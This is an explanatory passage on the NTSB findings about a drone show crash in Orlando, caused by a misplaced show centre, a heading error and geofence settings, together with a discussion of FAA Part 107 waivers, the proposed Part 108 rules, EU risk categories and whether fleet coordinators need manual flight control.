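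The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a drone show in which about five drones would not accept their launch data in the last minutes before take-off. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the show. They then rebooted the fleet, removed two drones that still had faults and started the countdown. The layers of drones rose unevenly at lift-off. As the drones lit up and moved to form the first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience.

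The preliminary report found that nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths and that the centre of the show was out of position. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news report on the later findings, states that the centre was off by about 5 metres, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site.

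The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which brought the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. Heading errors are easy to underestimate because their effect grows with distance. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 10 metres from the centre by 1.2 metres, but it moves a point 150 metres away by 18 metres.

The same rotation moved the geofence too close to the audience, according to the preliminary report. The fence was therefore not an independent check on the flight plan. The crew's laptop was also still set to a 5-metre fence, although 12 days earlier the company had reduced its standard to 1 metre. Designers should set a fence from surveyed map positions that stay fixed when someone moves or rotates the show.

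Even a correctly placed fence can't stop a drone that has lost control. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that fails at a height of 50 metres while moving horizontally at 10 metres a second falls for just over three seconds and lands about 32 metres further on. The distance between the fence and the audience has to allow for this.

### What the pilot could have stopped

The pilot's best chance to prevent the accident was before take-off. Five minutes was very little time to recheck 500 drones after a reboot, and the pilot could have delayed the show. WDBO reports that the company, Sky Elements, had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. The company has since added more setup time, extra pilot training and a check by a chief pilot or second-in-command.

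A second person is a good safeguard, but software could have caught some of these errors more reliably. Before launch, it could compare each drone's measured position with its planned starting position and check that every drone has the same version of the plan. If all the drones appear 5 metres too far to one side, the centre was probably misplaced, and the software should refuse to launch until someone corrects it.

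The uneven lift-off was a last warning before the drones collided on their way to the first picture. The pilot could in principle have aborted then, but he would have had to recognise the problem and act quickly. An automatic stop would have been a better safeguard at that stage.

After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and let the show continue. He told investigators that this was safer than pausing it, given the steps required, the difficulty of recovering drones in mid-air and the paths they were due to fly. The rest landed without further incident. His decision may well have been right, but the safe landings don't prove it, because the drones were still flying with settings that had just caused a crash. The company should have worked out and tested a safe way to stop the show long before that evening. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later suspended a remote pilot's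 licence for multiple safety violations at the show.

### One pilot and one drone under US rules

The Orlando show flew under an FAA waiver from Part 107, the main US rules for civil drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Under Section 107.35, nobody may fly more than one drone at a time, or act as pilot in command or visual observer for more than one. An operator supervising five drones therefore needs a waiver. The operator also needs permission to fly them out of sight, because Part 107 normally requires someone to keep each drone in view.

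To get a waiver, an applicant must convince the FAA that the proposed flights can be safe under the waiver's terms. This lets the FAA consider the particular drones, location and procedures, which makes more sense than setting one number for every kind of team. But a waiver covers a plan, and the Orlando crew made its mistakes while setting up the show. Requiring a recorded check before every launch as a condition of the waiver would help catch such mistakes.

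In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* describes the rules as performance-based and intended to make larger operations possible. Some of the drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, about 600 kilograms (DroneXL, 2025).

The proposal has two routes to approval. An operating permit would cover smaller, lower-risk operations, in eight categories that include package delivery, aerial surveying and "civic interest", according to the law firm Pillsbury. A permit holder could have up to 100 active drones for deliveries, or 25 for surveying. Larger fleets, or heavier and faster drones, would need an operating certificate. According to its fact sheet, the FAA would review these operations thoroughly before issuing a certificate, and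 would require a training programme and a formal system for managing safety.

The proposal also replaces the traditional pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor has overall responsibility for safety and security. A flight coordinator oversees the drones in flight and can monitor several at once. The training company Pilot Institute compares the coordinator to a pilot in command, but the coordinator would not need a pilot's certificate.

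The fleet limits don't restrict how many drones one coordinator may supervise, so a company with 100 drones could have one coordinator or 20. According to Pillsbury, the FAA would judge proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. This makes sense because fan-out depends on the task and the interface. But an average fan-out is poor evidence in an application. A company should show what happens when several drones need help at once, including how long the last one waits and what it does if help never comes.

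The proposal would ban flights over large open-air gatherings, but it wouldn't necessarily affect drone shows like Orlando's, which can operate under Part 107 with pilots keeping the drones in sight.

The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for issuing the final rule (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). On 8 December the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the rule, which it had received on 10 July. Until a final rule takes effect, an operator who wants to fly several drones under the civil rules still needs waivers. DLA Piper (2025), summarising industry comments, adds that the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond line of sight without giving existing holders a clear way to move to the new rules.

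Another dispute is over who has to give way. Under some circumstances, the proposal would give drones priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their positions. AOPA, an association of private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether it broadcasts or not. The FAA reopened public comments on the issue in January 2026. Whatever the final rule says, drones could still collide with an aircraft that doesn't broadcast if neither they nor their operator can detect it.

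### How Europe approves a drone team

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. Low-risk flights in its "open" category need no advance approval, but the pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight. Most flights beyond line of sight fall into the "specific" category. For these flights, the operator usually assesses the risks to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and applies to a national aviation authority for approval. Higher risks require stronger safeguards and better evidence that the safeguards work.

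European regulators therefore start from the risk of a particular operation, while the US proposal starts from categories of work, with limits on weight and fleet size. The difference is smaller for drone teams, since the FAA would also examine their plans individually. The US approach could speed up approval for a standard delivery service, but a designer with an unusual team will need a detailed safety case in either place.

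European rules define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene, and they don't allow such operations in the open category. By this definition, an on-the-loop team isn't autonomous, even if its agents make nearly all the decisions. But a pilot who can intervene can't necessarily fly the drone by hand, and this distinction is central to a dispute about the US proposal.

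### Should someone be able to fly by hand?

Part 108 would have coordinators use simplified controls and leave the flying to software. DroneXL quotes the FAA's reasoning that safety would come from the technology instead of human intervention. According to DLA Piper, operators warned that these controls would prevent a pilot from flying the drone directly. Some of them see manual flying as a backup for when the automation fails.

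The FAA's argument is strong for large teams. A coordinator who flies one drone by hand can't properly supervise the rest, and a person who rarely practises may not fly well in an emergency. Beyond line of sight, the pilot also depends on video and a radio link that may have failed along with the automation. No pilot could have steered the hundreds of drones in Orlando away from each other.

The operators' argument is more convincing for a single drone working close to a bridge or power line, where a skilled pilot may see a problem that the drone's sensors miss. Automation can also fail in ways its designers didn't expect. In the flights by Ludwig and colleagues, one drone missed its final waypoint in the wind and needed a manual override.

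A coordinator without a joystick could still intervene by ordering a drone to hold, land or fly to a waypoint. These commands require no piloting skill because software stabilises the drone, but they won't help if that software fails. The drone therefore needs a simple backup controller that works independently of its agent, and possibly a parachute.

Testers could compare the two approaches by simulating the same set of faults twice, once with trained pilots taking over by hand and once with coordinators who have only the simple commands and the backup controller. The pilots should have other drones to supervise at the same time, as they would in a real team when they needed to take over.
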